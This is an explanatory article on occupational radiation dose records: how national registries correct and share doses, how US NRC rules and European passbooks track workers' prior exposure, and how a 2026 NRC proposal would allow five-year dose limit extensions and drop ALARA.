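Canada gives the regulator control over changes. Suppose a worker packs a badge in a suitcase and an airport X-ray machine scans it. The badge has received a real dose, but the worker hasn't. The employer can't simply replace the figure in the registry. Under the CNSC's procedure, it must take these steps:

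1. The employer investigates and writes a report with reasons for the change and any calculations.
2. The worker signs a declaration about the proposed change. If the worker can't be found, the employer has to show that it made every effort.
3. The CNSC approves or refuses the request.
4. If it approves, the dosimetry service notifies the registry of the change.

The form includes the badge's serial number and the dates when the worker wore it, so that everyone is discussing the same reading. The worker's signature matters because a figure that is too high may lead to the worker losing a job, and one that is too low may understate the risk and weaken a later claim for compensation.

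Other federal authorities or the provinces and territories regulate X-ray users. For these users, the Federal Provincial Territorial Radiation Protection Committee's *Guidelines for Making Changes to Dose-Related Information in the National Dose Registry* (2006) set out a similar process. A regulator may approve a requested change, refuse it or choose a different figure, and the employer or worker may appeal. A dosimetry service can correct its own processing errors without approval, but it must tell the employer and keep a record of every change indefinitely.

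The 2006 guidelines also exempt corrections to a worker's name, date of birth, Social Insurance Number or employer. They are meant to give regulators control over doses without burdening them with minor requests. But correcting a Social Insurance Number could move an 18 mSv reading from one person's file to another's. That would change both lifetime totals by 18 mSv, more than most requests to alter a dose would.

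### How national registers differ

The main differences between registers are in who sends the data and how they identify the worker.

| Country | Run by | Who sends the doses, and how often | How the register identifies a person | Who can obtain a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Health Canada | Licensed dosimetry services, at an interval set in each licence | Social Insurance Number, names and birth details | The worker; regulators; employers in exceptional cases |
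| United States | NRC | Certain groups of licensees, once a year by 30 April | Social Security number or another identifier, and date of birth | The worker; organisations with the worker's signed authorisation |
| Germany | BfS | Dosimetry services, with further records from passbooks | SSR number, name at birth and date of birth | The worker; organisations that need the record for their tasks |
| South Korea (diagnostic X-ray staff) | Disease control agency | Five dosimetry centres, every quarter | Personal identification number, name, sex and date of birth | Researchers, with the worker's consent |
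| Australia | ARPANSA | Employers | Name, date of birth, sex and employee number | The worker |

In Canada, Germany and South Korea, laboratories send results to the register, so employers have fewer chances to lose or delay a reading, though the laboratories still depend on employers for workers' details. In the United States and Australia, employers send the doses. They can add information a badge doesn't provide, such as an estimate of the dose from material inside the body, but the register depends on each employer to report completely and on time.

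A register's size is a poor guide to how quickly it works. Australia's register is small, with records for about 72,000 workers (ARPANSA, 2025). The American register receives more than 72,000 records a year, but only after the year has ended.

South Korea divides its radiation workers between two registers. The disease control agency has kept one for diagnostic X-ray staff since 1996, and *Occupational Radiation Exposure and Validity of National Dosimetry Registry* describes the quarterly reports the agency receives. *Thyroid cancer risks among medical radiation workers in South Korea, 1996–2015* notes that hospital staff in nuclear medicine and radiation therapy are in the other register, which the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission keeps. A technologist who moved from the X-ray department to nuclear medicine would therefore have doses in both, and someone would have to combine them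 to get a lifetime total.

Britain and France also have central systems. *Overview of some European information systems used for dosimetric monitoring of workers* lists the Health and Safety Executive as in charge of Britain's Central Index of Dose Information, and the French nuclear safety authority as the manager of France's SISERI. In Britain, approved laboratories also have a large role in keeping records. The UK government's *JSP 392 Chapter 06 Dosimetry*, which sets rules for the armed forces, requires units with "classified" workers, those who may receive higher doses, to have an approved dosimetry service that assesses the doses and keeps the records.

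### Who may see the record

A lifetime dose record links a person's name and identity number to past employers and to a possible cause of cancer, information many people would prefer to keep private. HERCA notes that European data protection law treats doses as a special kind of personal data because they relate to health. Registers therefore need rules on access as well as protection against theft and loss.

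In 2013, Health Canada assessed the privacy risks of its registry on a scale from 1 to 4. It gave the sensitivity of the information a 3 and the involvement of outside organisations a 4. The second score reflects the registry's purpose, which is to collect data from private laboratories and share dose histories with regulators, employers and workers' compensation boards. Health Canada therefore can't protect the records simply by keeping them to itself.

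The American register gives a dose history to an organisation only with the worker's signed authorisation. South Korean researchers needed consent to compare interventional radiologists' own information with the national register. They matched people by name, sex and date of birth, then confirmed each match by checking the job and hospital.

Canada has recently moved further towards having workers share their own dose records. Workers can view and download their dose history immediately through a web portal, while a routine paper request usually takes up to ten working days. Health Canada now tells employers to get dose records from their employees, though it still accepts direct requests from employers in exceptional cases. The change gives workers more control over who sees their history, but a new employer may depend on the worker to download and share the report.

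## How a new site finds out what a worker has already received

To keep a new worker within the dose limit, a site needs to know the dose the worker received before starting there. A national registry often can't supply this in time, because readings reach it weeks or months after the exposure, or in the United States after the year has ended. The site therefore relies on a statement from the worker, a report from an earlier employer, or a document that the worker carries.

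### The American check on arrival

The federal rule is in the eCFR's *Determination of prior occupational dose*. A licensee has to find out how much dose a worker has received so far in the current year, and it may do any of the following:

- accept a signed statement from the worker or from the worker's most recent employer in radiation work
- accept an up-to-date NRC Form 4, a dose history that the worker signs and an employer countersigns
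- get a report from the most recent employer, or from the contractor that employs the worker now, by telephone, letter or electronic message

If the licensee can't confirm that a report is genuine, it has to ask for written verification. It then enters the history, period by period, on a Form 4 or a similar record, which the worker signs. If it has no report for a period, it notes that the data are not available.

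The worker's own statement is the quickest of these, but nobody else has to sign it, and a worker who needs the job has a reason to understate the dose. An employer's report avoids that problem, but the rule mentions only the most recent employer. If someone has worked at four plants since January, the fourth plant has its own readings, but its only record of doses at the other three is the history it collected when the worker arrived. An omission at one site can therefore carry over to every later one.

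The federal rule doesn't state when the licensee must have the current year's figure. Illinois's version, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency's *Determination of Prior Occupational Dose*, requires the figure before the worker enters a restricted area.

The NRC requires this check only if the new site expects to have to monitor the worker's dose. For effective dose, that means the worker is likely to receive more than 0.5 rem there, which is 10 per cent of the annual limit. The threshold doesn't include doses received elsewhere, so someone who arrived with 4.8 rem for the year and received another 0.4 rem would end the year at 5.2 rem, over the 5 rem limit, at a site that had no duty to ask about the earlier dose. Such cases must be rare, since few workers come near 4.8 rem.

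Nuclear plants typically go beyond the rule by testing workers for radioactive material inside the body on arrival and again on departure. The NRC accepted an industry proposal that plants pass any measurable result on to the next plant, even if it is below the 10 per cent threshold, because a plant can't predict where else a worker will go that year. A worker who took in enough material for a dose of 0.3 rem at each of four plants would have a total dose of 1.2 rem, although no single plant would have had to monitor it.

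### When the record is missing

If the licensee can't get a complete record for the current year, it has to reduce the worker's allowance by 1.25 rem, a quarter of the annual limit, for each calendar quarter without records. This applies only to quarters in which the worker did something that could have led to exposure, so three months of driving a taxi cost nothing. If D is the dose that the records do show and n is the number of undocumented quarters, the remaining allowance in rem is:

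$$5 - D - 1.25\,n$$

The NRC (1991) gave the example of an experienced worker who joins a company on 1 July without any records. Two quarters are missing, so the company must limit the worker's dose to 5 − 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 rem until the records arrive. The last column of the table is for a worker whose records then show 0.05 rem a quarter, about the 2024 average for Americans with readings from several licensees.

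| Undocumented quarters | Allowance without the records | Allowance once the records arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 rem | 4.95 rem |
| 2 | 2.5 rem | 4.9 rem |
| 3 | 1.25 rem | 4.85 rem |
| 4 | none | 4.8 rem |

With all four quarters missing, the worker may receive no more than a member of the public, which is 0.1 rem a year.

The deduction gives both the worker and the contractor a reason to find missing records. Suppose a repair job will give each person about 3 rem. A worker with two undocumented quarters has an allowance of only 2.5 rem and can't do the job, so the worker loses the pay and the contractor has to find someone else. Without the deduction, both would have a reason to leave the record missing, because the unknown dose would count as zero and the worker would start with the full 5 rem. The incentive is weaker for ordinary jobs. Someone who expects to receive 0.2 rem can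 work just as well with an allowance of 2.5 rem as with 4.9.

The deduction can be unfair because it falls on the worker, while the earlier employer, which has the records, loses nothing by withholding them. Anyone leaving a job can ask for a written report of the dose received there that year, as the NRC noted in *Occupational Dose Records, Labeling Containers, and the Total Effective Dose Equivalent* (2007). The worker's own signed statement can also fill a gap. But a licensee may refuse to rely on that statement, and a worker who didn't ask for the report in time may find that the old employer has closed or doesn't answer. That worker then loses 1.25 rem of allowable dose for each quarter without records. The deduction is also the same for every type of work, so a hospital technologist who has never received more than a few hundredths of a rem loses as much as a radiographer.

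For a few workers, the deduction is too small. The NRC's present limit applies to the whole year, so a worker could lawfully have received 4 rem in a single quarter. If that quarter's record is missing, the new site deducts 1.25 rem and may allow another 3.75, for a total of 7.75 rem. The 1.25 rem deduction is a compromise that greatly overstates most people's dose and can understate the highest ones. During the consultation on the 1991 rules, one proposal would have set a separate quarterly limit, perhaps 0.5 rem, for workers whose records hadn't arrived. That would have been safer in this example, but would have kept more people off ordinary high-dose jobs.

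Before the 1991 revision, licensees had to assume that a worker had received the full limit in any undocumented period, and the assumed dose went into the permanent record. Several people objected that these "fictitious" doses would mislead later research on cancer. If 1,000 workers had each received 0.5 rem but their records showed 5 rem, researchers would divide any extra cancers by ten times the true dose and make radiation seem a tenth as harmful as it is. The NRC agreed, and licensees now reduce a worker's limit for undocumented periods only to control the current year's dose, leaving a gap in the permanent record.

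### A dose history that travels with the worker

In the same consultation, the NRC received a suggestion for a "traveling dose history", especially for workers who move between sites or have two employers at once. The current employer would keep the master record, and the worker would take it to the next employer.

The NRC replied that it could regulate only its licensees, not individual workers, so licensees had to be responsible for keeping and sending dose histories. It acknowledged that Japan and other countries had successfully used a "passport" with security and dose information. It thought its own rule produced a similar record, though each new employer would have to update it.

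The NRC couldn't punish workers for failing to carry the document because it had no authority over them. That doesn't explain why it couldn't have required licensees to issue the document and fill it in, roughly as European law requires of employers and sites.

For people with two jobs at once, the NRC's simplest solution was for the employers to split the 5 rem limit. Each would keep the worker's dose below half of it, or they could agree on unequal shares. A nurse at two hospitals would then stay under the limit even if the hospitals never exchanged dose readings. But each hospital has to know about the other job, and neither can use the other's unused share without comparing doses.

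### How the European passbook works

In the early 1980s, itinerant workers received 80 per cent or more of the collective dose at most nuclear facilities, and usually had higher individual doses than the permanent staff. These findings come from *Ongoing efforts of HERCA on the Harmonisation of the Radiological Monitoring Systems*, a paper by the European regulators Fremout, Amor Calvo and colleagues. The European safety standards of 1980 had no explicit provisions for these workers.

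The European Communities' *Council Directive 90/641/Euratom* (1990) required member states to give "outside workers", its term for itinerant workers, the same protection as a site's permanent staff. It covered workers in category A, the group that may receive higher doses. Each state had until the end of 1993 to set up either a central national network or an individual document for every such worker, and had to guard the system against forgery and misuse. The individual document became known as the radiation passbook.

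The directive stayed in force until February 2018, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1990/641*. Its successor, which the EU (2013) adopted as part of a general revision of the safety standards, specifies the information that has to pass between employer and site:

| When | Who provides it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the job | The employer | The employer's details and the worker's category; medical fitness, any restrictions, and how long the last medical result is valid; doses for at least the last five calendar years, including the current one |
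| After the job | The site | The dates of the job; an estimate of the effective dose; doses to parts of the body if the exposure was uneven; an estimate of any radioactive material taken in |

The 1990 directive also required the worker's earlier doses, but didn't specify how many years they had to cover. Five years of records is enough to check a worker against both the ICRP's five-year limit and an annual limit.

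When a worker arrives, the site's staff read the passbook to see whether the worker is medically fit and how much more dose the limit allows. During the job, the worker usually wears an electronic dosimeter as well as the official badge. HERCA's *Guidance on the implementation of a radiation passbook and its practical use* (2012) tells the site to write the electronic reading in the passbook, so that the next site has a figure before the official one arrives.

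Suppose a worker finishes a job on 31 March with an electronic reading of 3.1 mSv and starts elsewhere the next day. The second site can count the 3.1 mSv immediately, but the laboratory may not report the official result, say 2.9 mSv, until May. The employer must then make sure the official result reaches both the passbook and the national register. The year's total must include only one of the two figures, because adding both would record 6.0 mSv for a single exposure.

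Some countries use the passbook mainly to cover this delay. In Estonia, the environmental authority's guide, Keskkonnaamet (2021), tells employers to enter the current year's doses in the passbook if those doses are not yet in the national register.

*Occupational Exposures*, a chapter of the EU's 2013 directive, divides the duties among site, employer and worker much as the IAEA does.

### Crossing a border

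A good central register can provide most of this information within one country without a passbook, but countries usually don't share a register. The 1990 directive therefore required an individual document for every outside worker who crossed a border, until the Community had a uniform system "such as a computer network". The 2013 directive lets each state decide whether to issue passbooks. In HERCA's 2021 survey, 21 of 24 countries used them and another was preparing one.

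The passbook shows the foreign site how much dose the worker has received, but the two countries may have different limits. HERCA advises that the stricter limit should generally apply, and that the employer and the site should agree on the limit in their contract before the work starts. Suppose a worker with 14 mSv in the passbook comes from a country with an annual limit of 20 mSv and goes to one that allows 50 mSv. The foreign site could lawfully let its own staff with the same history receive another 36 mSv, but should let this worker receive no more than 6 mSv.

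Staff at the site also need to recognise the document, so the Nuclear Institute's *Personal Dosimetry Management*, a guide for the British nuclear industry, includes pictures of foreign passbooks. The French one is a green booklet without medical data, the German one is yellow, Finland and Sweden use two sheets of A4 paper, and Estonia has dose cards. The guide also treats the American Form 4 as a passbook. It reports that some Lithuanian workers have arrived with dose records from the Ignalina nuclear plant instead of a passbook, and that British passbooks have been used incorrectly in Sweden.

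The common European system has been slow to arrive. HERCA approved a standard set of contents for passbooks in 2010 and then began to study electronic exchange between countries. It hoped to find European funding for this in 2014. In 2021, passbooks were still on paper in 15 of the 24 countries, and half of the comments HERCA received about them concerned the need for an electronic one. Data protection is one obstacle, because an electronic passbook would make health-related information available to many employers and sites in several countries.

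### Where passbooks fail

A passbook can give a false total even if every entry is correct. Fremout and colleagues warn that someone who works in two countries or for two employers may end up with two passbooks. If each recorded 15 mSv, the worker would have received 30 mSv but could show either passbook and appear to have 5 mSv left under a limit of 20 mSv. The 2013 directive requires states to prevent anyone from holding two valid passbooks at once. To do that, the issuing authority needs a central list that links each passbook number to one worker.

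Fremout and colleagues considered three ways to improve the system. A full electronic exchange would bring all of a worker's data together, but it would be expensive and would need strong privacy protection. A magnetic card carried by the worker would be more convenient than paper but have much the same faults. The cheapest option was a shared database that listed passbooks but not doses. This would stop a second country from issuing a duplicate passbook, but a site would still depend on the passbook's entries for the worker's doses.

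Countries told HERCA that workers or employers sometimes lose passbooks or fail to return them for more than ten years, though this isn't common. Someone who moves abroad permanently may also lose part of their record, because the earlier doses stay in the old country's register and nobody guarantees that they will reach the new one. The size of the problem is hard to estimate because nine of the 24 countries had no figures for how many outside workers they have or how many companies employ them.

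Switzerland introduced radiation booklets in the 1960s to record personal, employment and dose information for every radiation worker. *Dosimetric data on radiation workers in Switzerland* (Moser, 1991) describes the booklet as the most complete account of a person's exposure. But the booklets didn't give the authorities an overall view, because employers kept them, and there were about 15,000 employers for some 55,000 workers. Anyone who wanted to add up doses across the country would have had to write to thousands of dental practices, hospitals and firms.

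The laboratories that read the badges were an easier source because there were only ten. But they sent the results to employers, and their files often lacked full personal details. The three authorities that supervised radiation workers agreed to build a national registry, which began a test phase in 1990 and received doses from the laboratories every month.

The laboratories also sent in older data, and the first batch covered about 100,000 people. It included doses that workers had received before their current laboratory began to monitor them, as stated on an application form. These figures were often wrong, and nobody could tell whether a zero meant no dose or a box left blank. The registry added codes to mark histories as complete, reliable, unreliable or unknown.

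Three laboratories had checked the forms against the booklets, and their workers' histories were reliable. So the booklets were valuable for an individual worker's history, though almost useless for a national total. Contract workers at nuclear plants were still a problem, because they were among the people most likely to have worked at several sites, and someone would have had to search the files of each of their employers.

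### A database run by the industry

American nuclear plants pass on dose histories through their own system, the Personnel Access Data System (PADS). *Nuclear Measurement plays an important role in Nuclear Power Plant staffing*, an account by the nuclear company AREVA, describes it as a network of computer systems with a central database. PADS contains workers' doses, confirmations of background checks, information on fitness for duty, and records of training and skills. A group of electricity companies began the project in the early 1980s to speed up staffing. They agreed on rules in 1988, and the system was running by 1989. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, took over supervision in 1994 and extended the system to every operating plant in the country.

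The plants had a commercial reason to share. A refuelling shutdown needs hundreds of contractors at short notice, and a plant loses time if it has to repeat each person's background check and training. Plants could share dose histories along with these records at little extra cost. This may explain why the industry built a common system without a legal requirement, while hospitals, which have less need to clear large crews quickly, mostly rely on asking one another.

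PADS covers the right group for most purposes, since nearly all the people with readings from several licensees work at reactors. It is little help with a worker who comes from a hospital or a radiography firm, unless a plant has already entered the worker's earlier dose. AREVA's account gives no figures for how quickly plants enter doses or how often they make mistakes.

The NRC found no hidden breaches of the annual limit even for 1985 to 1988, before PADS was running, so PADS can't be the only reason for their absence. The plants must already have been sharing dose information in some other way, or keeping doses low enough that workers' totals stayed under the limit anyway.

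### How far back the check should go

Until 2008, an American licensee had two duties when a monitored worker arrived. It had to determine the dose for the current year, and it had to try to obtain the records of all the worker's earlier doses. The second duty dated from a time when the limit itself depended on a lifetime total. Under the old rules, a worker could receive up to 3 rem in a quarter, or 12 rem in a year, as long as the lifetime dose in rem stayed within:

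$$5\,(N - 18)$$

where N is the worker's age. A 30-year-old could have a lifetime total of up to 60 rem. If the records showed 55 rem, only 5 rem remained, but if they showed 20 rem, the worker could receive the full 12 rem that year. A site couldn't apply this limit without the whole history.

The 1991 revision replaced the formula with the annual limit of 5 rem. After that, the rules used lifetime records only for "planned special exposures", rare jobs for which a licensee may authorise a dose above the annual limit. According to the NRC, some licensees also used the records voluntarily to follow recommendations on lifetime dose or average dose over several years. Licensees still had to ask workers' earlier employers for the records, though most licensees didn't use them.

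The industry asked the NRC to drop the duty to seek workers' lifetime dose records. The NRC's *Proposed Rulemaking to Amend 10 CFR Parts 19, 20, and 50* (2005) traces the request to a May 2001 workshop on reducing unnecessary regulation, after which the Nuclear Energy Institute submitted a list of suggested changes. The NRC's formal proposal, published in September 2006, would remove the duty except before a planned special exposure, and keep the duty to determine the current year's dose.

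The NRC received 16 letters about the whole package of changes, and most of those who wrote about lifetime records agreed with the proposal. Two commenters said that the NRC had underestimated the savings by $20 per person, because a licensee typically wrote to two earlier licensees about each new employee and each reply cost about $10. The NRC accepted this figure.

One objection was that lifetime records would disappear, and researchers would lose the chance to study the effects of low doses. The NRC answered that licensees would still have to record doses and report them each year, so researchers could still assemble a history from several sites. This is a good answer for nuclear plants, whose reports go to the national register, but it is less convincing for hospitals and most radiography firms. They don't have to send in annual reports, so a worker's history there stays in separate employers'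 files.

Another commenter predicted that the savings wouldn't last, because licensees would have to reconstruct the earlier doses if the NRC ever adopted a limit averaged over several years, as the ICRP recommends. The NRC replied that the records would still exist and that licensees could collect them then.

In December 2007 the NRC adopted the proposal with its wording unchanged, and the change took effect on 3 January 2008. States that license radioactive material themselves did not have to adopt it. The September 2024 version of the Code of Maine Rules' *Determination and records of prior occupational dose* still requires an attempt to obtain records of cumulative dose, as do the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Records*. A radiography firm in Maine may therefore have to look further back in a worker's dose history than a nuclear plant does.

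A site that wants a lifetime history can still request one from the federal databases. REIRS's *How to Submit a Dose History Request* covers both the NRC's register and a separate one for the Department of Energy's workers. One request can include up to ten people, each of whom must sign a release. Staff can search by name and date of birth, but the NRC's *Requests for Dose Records* recommends adding the Social Security number to make sure they find the right person.

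The prediction about multi-year limits has partly come true. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting some workers exceed the annual limit if the site first obtains their doses for the current year and the four before it. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing says the change could take effect in early 2027. Workers with incomplete five-year records would not be eligible. The deduction of 1.25 rem for each undocumented quarter of the current year would not change.

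## Allowing more dose to workers whose earlier years were low

The deduction for missing quarters lowers a worker's dose limit. American rules have also offered a higher limit to workers whose records are complete. The terms for the higher limit changed in 1991, and in July 2026 the NRC proposed changing them again.

### The lifetime formula

Until 1991, a worker could receive up to 3 rem a quarter within the lifetime total of 5 × (age − 18) rem, but only if the licensee had documented the worker's whole dose history. Otherwise the limit was 1.25 rem a quarter, or 5 rem a year. The history mattered most on short jobs with high doses. For example, only workers with a documented history could do a repair that gave each person 2.5 rem in a fortnight, even if the others had never received any dose.

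The formula allowed workers 5 rem for every year since they turned 18, whether or not they had worked with radiation. Someone who started at 40 with no earlier dose therefore had an unused allowance of 110 rem and could receive 12 rem a year for 15 years, a total of 180 rem (1.8 sieverts). By the rule of thumb of 5 per cent per sievert, that would add about 9 percentage points to the risk of a fatal cancer. A colleague who had received 5 rem every year since 18 had no unused allowance and could receive only 5 rem a year. Both could reach much the same lifetime total, but the late starter could receive it far faster.

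### Special exposures that nobody has used

The 1991 revision replaced the formula with a limit of 5 rem a year and allowed planned doses above that limit only through a "planned special exposure." This lets a worker receive up to 5 rem on top of the annual limit, for a total of 10 rem in one year. These extra doses are limited to 25 rem over a worker's lifetime.

The licensee must first find out about all the worker's earlier special exposures and every dose that ever exceeded a limit. Accidents count too, so someone who once received 8 rem in a year by mistake has already used 3 of the 25 rem. Most workers have no such doses, but a licensee can only confirm this by checking the worker's whole career.

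The NRC says no licensee has ever used a planned special exposure, and it has never received the report required after one. It attributes this to paperwork that it considers out of proportion to the risk, and to the rule's statement that these exposures are for exceptional circumstances. When a job would take a worker over the limit, licensees add shielding or divide the work among more people.

A simpler explanation is that few workers come near 5 rem. In the NRC's figures for 2024, only 130 people had 2 rem or more, and nobody exceeded 5. The NRC also notes that some licensees set their own ceilings below the legal limit, so a worker would reach the site's ceiling first. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to count the jobs for which licensees hired extra people because of the 5 rem limit. The NRC says this happens occasionally, normally during maintenance, but gives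 no number.

### The extension proposed in 2026

The NRC's new proposal would keep planned special exposures and add an easier alternative, the planned occupational dose limit extension. The extension would let a worker use unused dose allowance from the previous four years in the current year.

The NRC published the proposal on 15 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 August, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's rulemaking, listed 31 December 2026 as the date for the final rule. By September, it had changed the date to 17 February 2027. The NRC plans for the rule to take effect 30 days after publication. As of mid-November, the rule was still a proposal, and its terms could still change.

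Let P be the worker's dose over the previous four years and C the dose so far this year, both in rem. The worker may then receive whichever of these is smaller:

$$25 - P - C \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10 - C$$

The first figure is what remains of a five-year total of 25 rem, or 5 rem a year. The second keeps the dose in any single year to 10 rem. A worker who received 8 rem over the past four years and 4 rem this year has 13 rem left of the five-year total, but may receive only 6 rem more this year because of the annual cap.

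| Past four years | This year so far | Unspent from 25 rem | Left under the 10 rem cap | May still receive | Under the ordinary limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rem | 0 rem | 25 rem | 10 rem | 10 rem | 5 rem |
| 8 rem | 4 rem | 13 rem | 6 rem | 6 rem | 1 rem |
| 17 rem | 4 rem | 4 rem | 6 rem | 4 rem | 1 rem |
| 20 rem | 4 rem | 1 rem | 6 rem | 1 rem | 1 rem |

The five-year total matters only if the worker received more than 15 rem in the previous four years, an average of 3.75 rem a year. Hardly any American workers receive that much, so the extension would double the annual limit to 10 rem for nearly all of them, provided the records were complete.

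A worker whose records are incomplete for any of the five years can't get an extension. In the second row of the table, a missing record from three years ago would cut the remaining allowance from 6 rem to 1 rem, even if the missing dose was probably small. Workers and contractors therefore have a strong reason to find old records, but only if they expect a job that needs the extension.

The licensee and the worker's employer would have to authorise the extension in writing before the worker passed the ordinary limit. They would also have to explain the purpose of the job, the expected dose and the risks. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. The extension would not apply to the limit for the lens of the eye, because the NRC considers the risk of cataracts too uncertain.

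| | Before 1991 | Planned special exposure | Proposed extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| History needed | Lifetime dose | All earlier special exposures and doses over a limit | All doses in this year and the previous four |
| Most dose in one year | 12 rem | 10 rem | 10 rem |
| Longer-term cap | Lifetime total of 5 × (age − 18) rem | 25 rem above the annual limits over a lifetime | 25 rem in total over five years |
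| If the history is incomplete | 1.25 rem a quarter | Not available | Not available |

The five-year cap of 25 rem applies only when a licensee authorises an extension. Under the proposed text, dose from an extension does not reduce the worker's ordinary limit in later years. Someone with no earlier dose could therefore receive 10 rem in each of two years and the ordinary 5 rem in each of the next three, a total of 35 rem in five years. This would be very unusual, but a stricter rule could prevent it by applying the five-year cap every year.

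States that license radioactive material themselves would have to adopt the extension almost word for word, so that workers could use it in several states in the same year. But the provision that excludes workers with incomplete records is in a separate section, which states without planned special exposures don't have to copy. Those states would still have to require licensees to find out the worker's doses for all five years. A gap in the records might therefore matter more in some states than in others.

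### When a five-year file counts as complete

The proposal doesn't define a complete record. This matters because another of its provisions would let licensees leave some doses without a number. Licensees must monitor a worker who is likely to receive more than 0.5 rem in a year. If the worker's dose turned out to be no more than a tenth of that, or 0.05 rem (0.5 mSv), the licensee could note that it was too small to record instead of giving a figure.

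| Sites a year with such a note | Most dose hidden in one year | Most dose hidden in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 rem | 0.25 rem |
| 3 | 0.15 rem | 0.75 rem |
| 10 | 0.5 rem | 2.5 rem |

Americans with readings from several licensees average about three sites a year. If the worker with 13 rem left had three notes a year, the true remainder would be at least 12.25 rem, and the annual cap would still allow 6 rem more. The notes could matter for someone close to the five-year cap. Suppose a worker's file shows 17 rem for the past four years and 2 rem for this year, plus ten notes in each of the five years. The site could authorise another 6 rem, and the worker's five-year total might reach 27.5 rem. But few people with such high doses would also have 50 very small ones.

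A file with notes is complete enough for applying a dose limit because the highest possible total is known, which isn't true of a file with a missing quarter. A cautious site could add 0.05 rem for each note, though the proposal doesn't require this. The notes are less suitable for research, because someone studying low doses would have a range where there used to be a measurement.

Work below the monitoring threshold can leave more dose uncounted, because the site might keep no record of it. Three such sites a year could leave up to 7.5 rem uncounted over five years, ten times as much as three notes a year.

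The proposal would also let licensees choose between several methods of calculating dose without asking for approval, so a five-year total could combine results from different methods. The NRC would allow this, following the ICRP's advice that such figures can be added without correction. But if a licensee used its own weighting factors, its results could be added to other doses only under conditions the NRC set when it approved the method. A later site would therefore need to know how each figure was calculated.

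Radiography firms have the highest average worker doses of any group that reports to the NRC, so their staff may be among the most likely to need an extension. The proposal would delete the federal list of duties for these firms' radiation safety officers. According to the NRC's *Supporting Statement for Information Collections*, one of those duties is to make sure that staff use their dosimeters properly and that someone keeps the results. The NRC expects the deletion to save 594 firms about 33,000 hours of paperwork a year, or 56 hours each. Firms would still have a general duty to keep dose records, but no rule would make a particular person responsible for them.

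### Breaches that would not need a report

Licensees currently have to report any dose above the annual limit of 5 rem. Under the proposal, they would have to report an unplanned breach only if the worker's total for that year and the previous four exceeded 25 rem. For example, a worker with 8 rem from the past four years might receive 7 rem this year because nobody was watching the total. The licensee would still have broken the limit, but wouldn't have to report it because the five-year total is only 15 rem. A separate rule on sudden incidents would remain, so the change would mainly affect doses that build up over weeks or months.

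The licensee needs five years of records to know whether a breach is reportable. But the ordinary check on arrival covers only the current year, and the proposal requires the longer history only before an extension or a special exposure. Suppose a worker received 20 rem at other sites over the past four years and receives 6 rem this year. The five-year total of 26 rem is reportable, but a licensee with only this year's records would see 6 rem and might conclude that it had nothing to report.

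Under the proposal, missing records would therefore prevent an extension but could make an accidental breach look too small to report. The NRC could remove the second effect by requiring a report whenever the five-year history was incomplete.

### The arguments for and against

The NRC mainly argues that the annual limit exists to keep a worker's lifetime risk acceptable. It describes annual limits as "essentially fractionated lifetime totals", used because lifetime exposure "is not a practical value to measure". A worker who received less than the limit in earlier years has not yet taken on all the risk that the rules accept. Ten rem in a year is also too little to cause burns or similar injuries.

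Canada does add up lifetime doses, so the difficulty is partly that American records often leave out hospitals and state-licensed firms. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the 6 rem in the example would add about 0.3 percentage points to the worker's risk of a fatal cancer, however low the earlier doses were. The low earlier doses mean only that the worker's total would still be below what the law could have allowed.

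The argument about cost is stronger. Suppose a repair involves 18 person-rem. Four people could do it at 4.5 rem each, or three at 6 rem each under an extension. If risk is proportional to dose, the expected number of cancers is the same, and the smaller crew is cheaper. The smaller crew might also receive less dose overall, since fewer people would walk in and out of the radiation area. But each of the three would bear a third more risk than each of the four, so it matters whether they could refuse without losing work. The proposed conditions require the licensee to inform the worker but include nothing about consent.

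Cindy Folkers of the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear International objects to the NRC's whole proposal, writing in *Reframing radiation exposure as a “benefit”* (2026) that it would double the radiation exposure allowed for workers. That is right for a single year with an extension, but the ordinary annual limit would stay at 5 rem and the usual five-year maximum at 25 rem. Still, an American worker could receive 10 rem (100 mSv) in one year, which is twice the maximum the ICRP recommends for any single year and equal to the maximum it recommends over five years.

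The NRC had refused a simpler version of the same change. In 2015, petitioners asked it to raise the annual limit to 10 rem, partly on the grounds that low doses of radiation are good for people. The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for that claim. The extension doesn't rely on the claim and has conditions the petitioners' limit lacked, but it would allow almost any worker with complete records to receive the same 10 rem in a year.

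Much of the controversy concerns another part of the proposal, which would remove the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", known as ALARA. Licensees must take reasonable steps to reduce doses even when they are already below the limits. The NRC considers this too subjective and thinks it has led to spending on very small risks. It proposed the change after the president ordered it in May 2025 to reconsider the principle. Instead of following ALARA, licensees would take specific measures when doses exceed set levels, such as training above 0.1 rem a year and individual monitoring above 0.5 rem.

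Doses could rise as a result. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the change was only "removing the ambiguity" and that he didn't expect major changes at existing large reactors (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). The NRC also told McDermott that its limits are well below levels associated with health effects. That is hard to reconcile with the study its proposal cites, which found that any threshold for such effects would be no higher than 1 rem.

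The extension depends on ALARA having worked. As the NRC acknowledges, workers have so much unused dose largely because licensees have kept doses far below the limit. If licensees relaxed those efforts, workers would receive more dose in ordinary years and could also receive up to 10 rem in an exceptional one.

Folkers also objects that the NRC's economic analysis counts increased exposure as a benefit and leaves out the cost of treating cancer. The NRC expects the whole package to save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year, and it values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. At that value, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel the savings. This is roughly 30 per cent of the dose that licensees reported for all workers in 2024, and the percentage would be lower if the $5,200 were adjusted for inflation.

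## Doses that never reach the central register

Most American users of radioactive material don't have to send their workers' doses to the national register. The NRC's *Reporting of Occupational Exposure*, a staff paper for a consultation that opened in July 2014, lists the seven categories of licensee that must report each year:

- commercial nuclear power reactors
- industrial radiographers
- firms that process nuclear fuel or make it
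- makers and distributors of certain radioactive products, including nuclear pharmacies, which prepare radioactive drugs for hospitals
- separate storage sites for spent fuel
- underground repositories for high-level waste
- disposal sites for low-level waste

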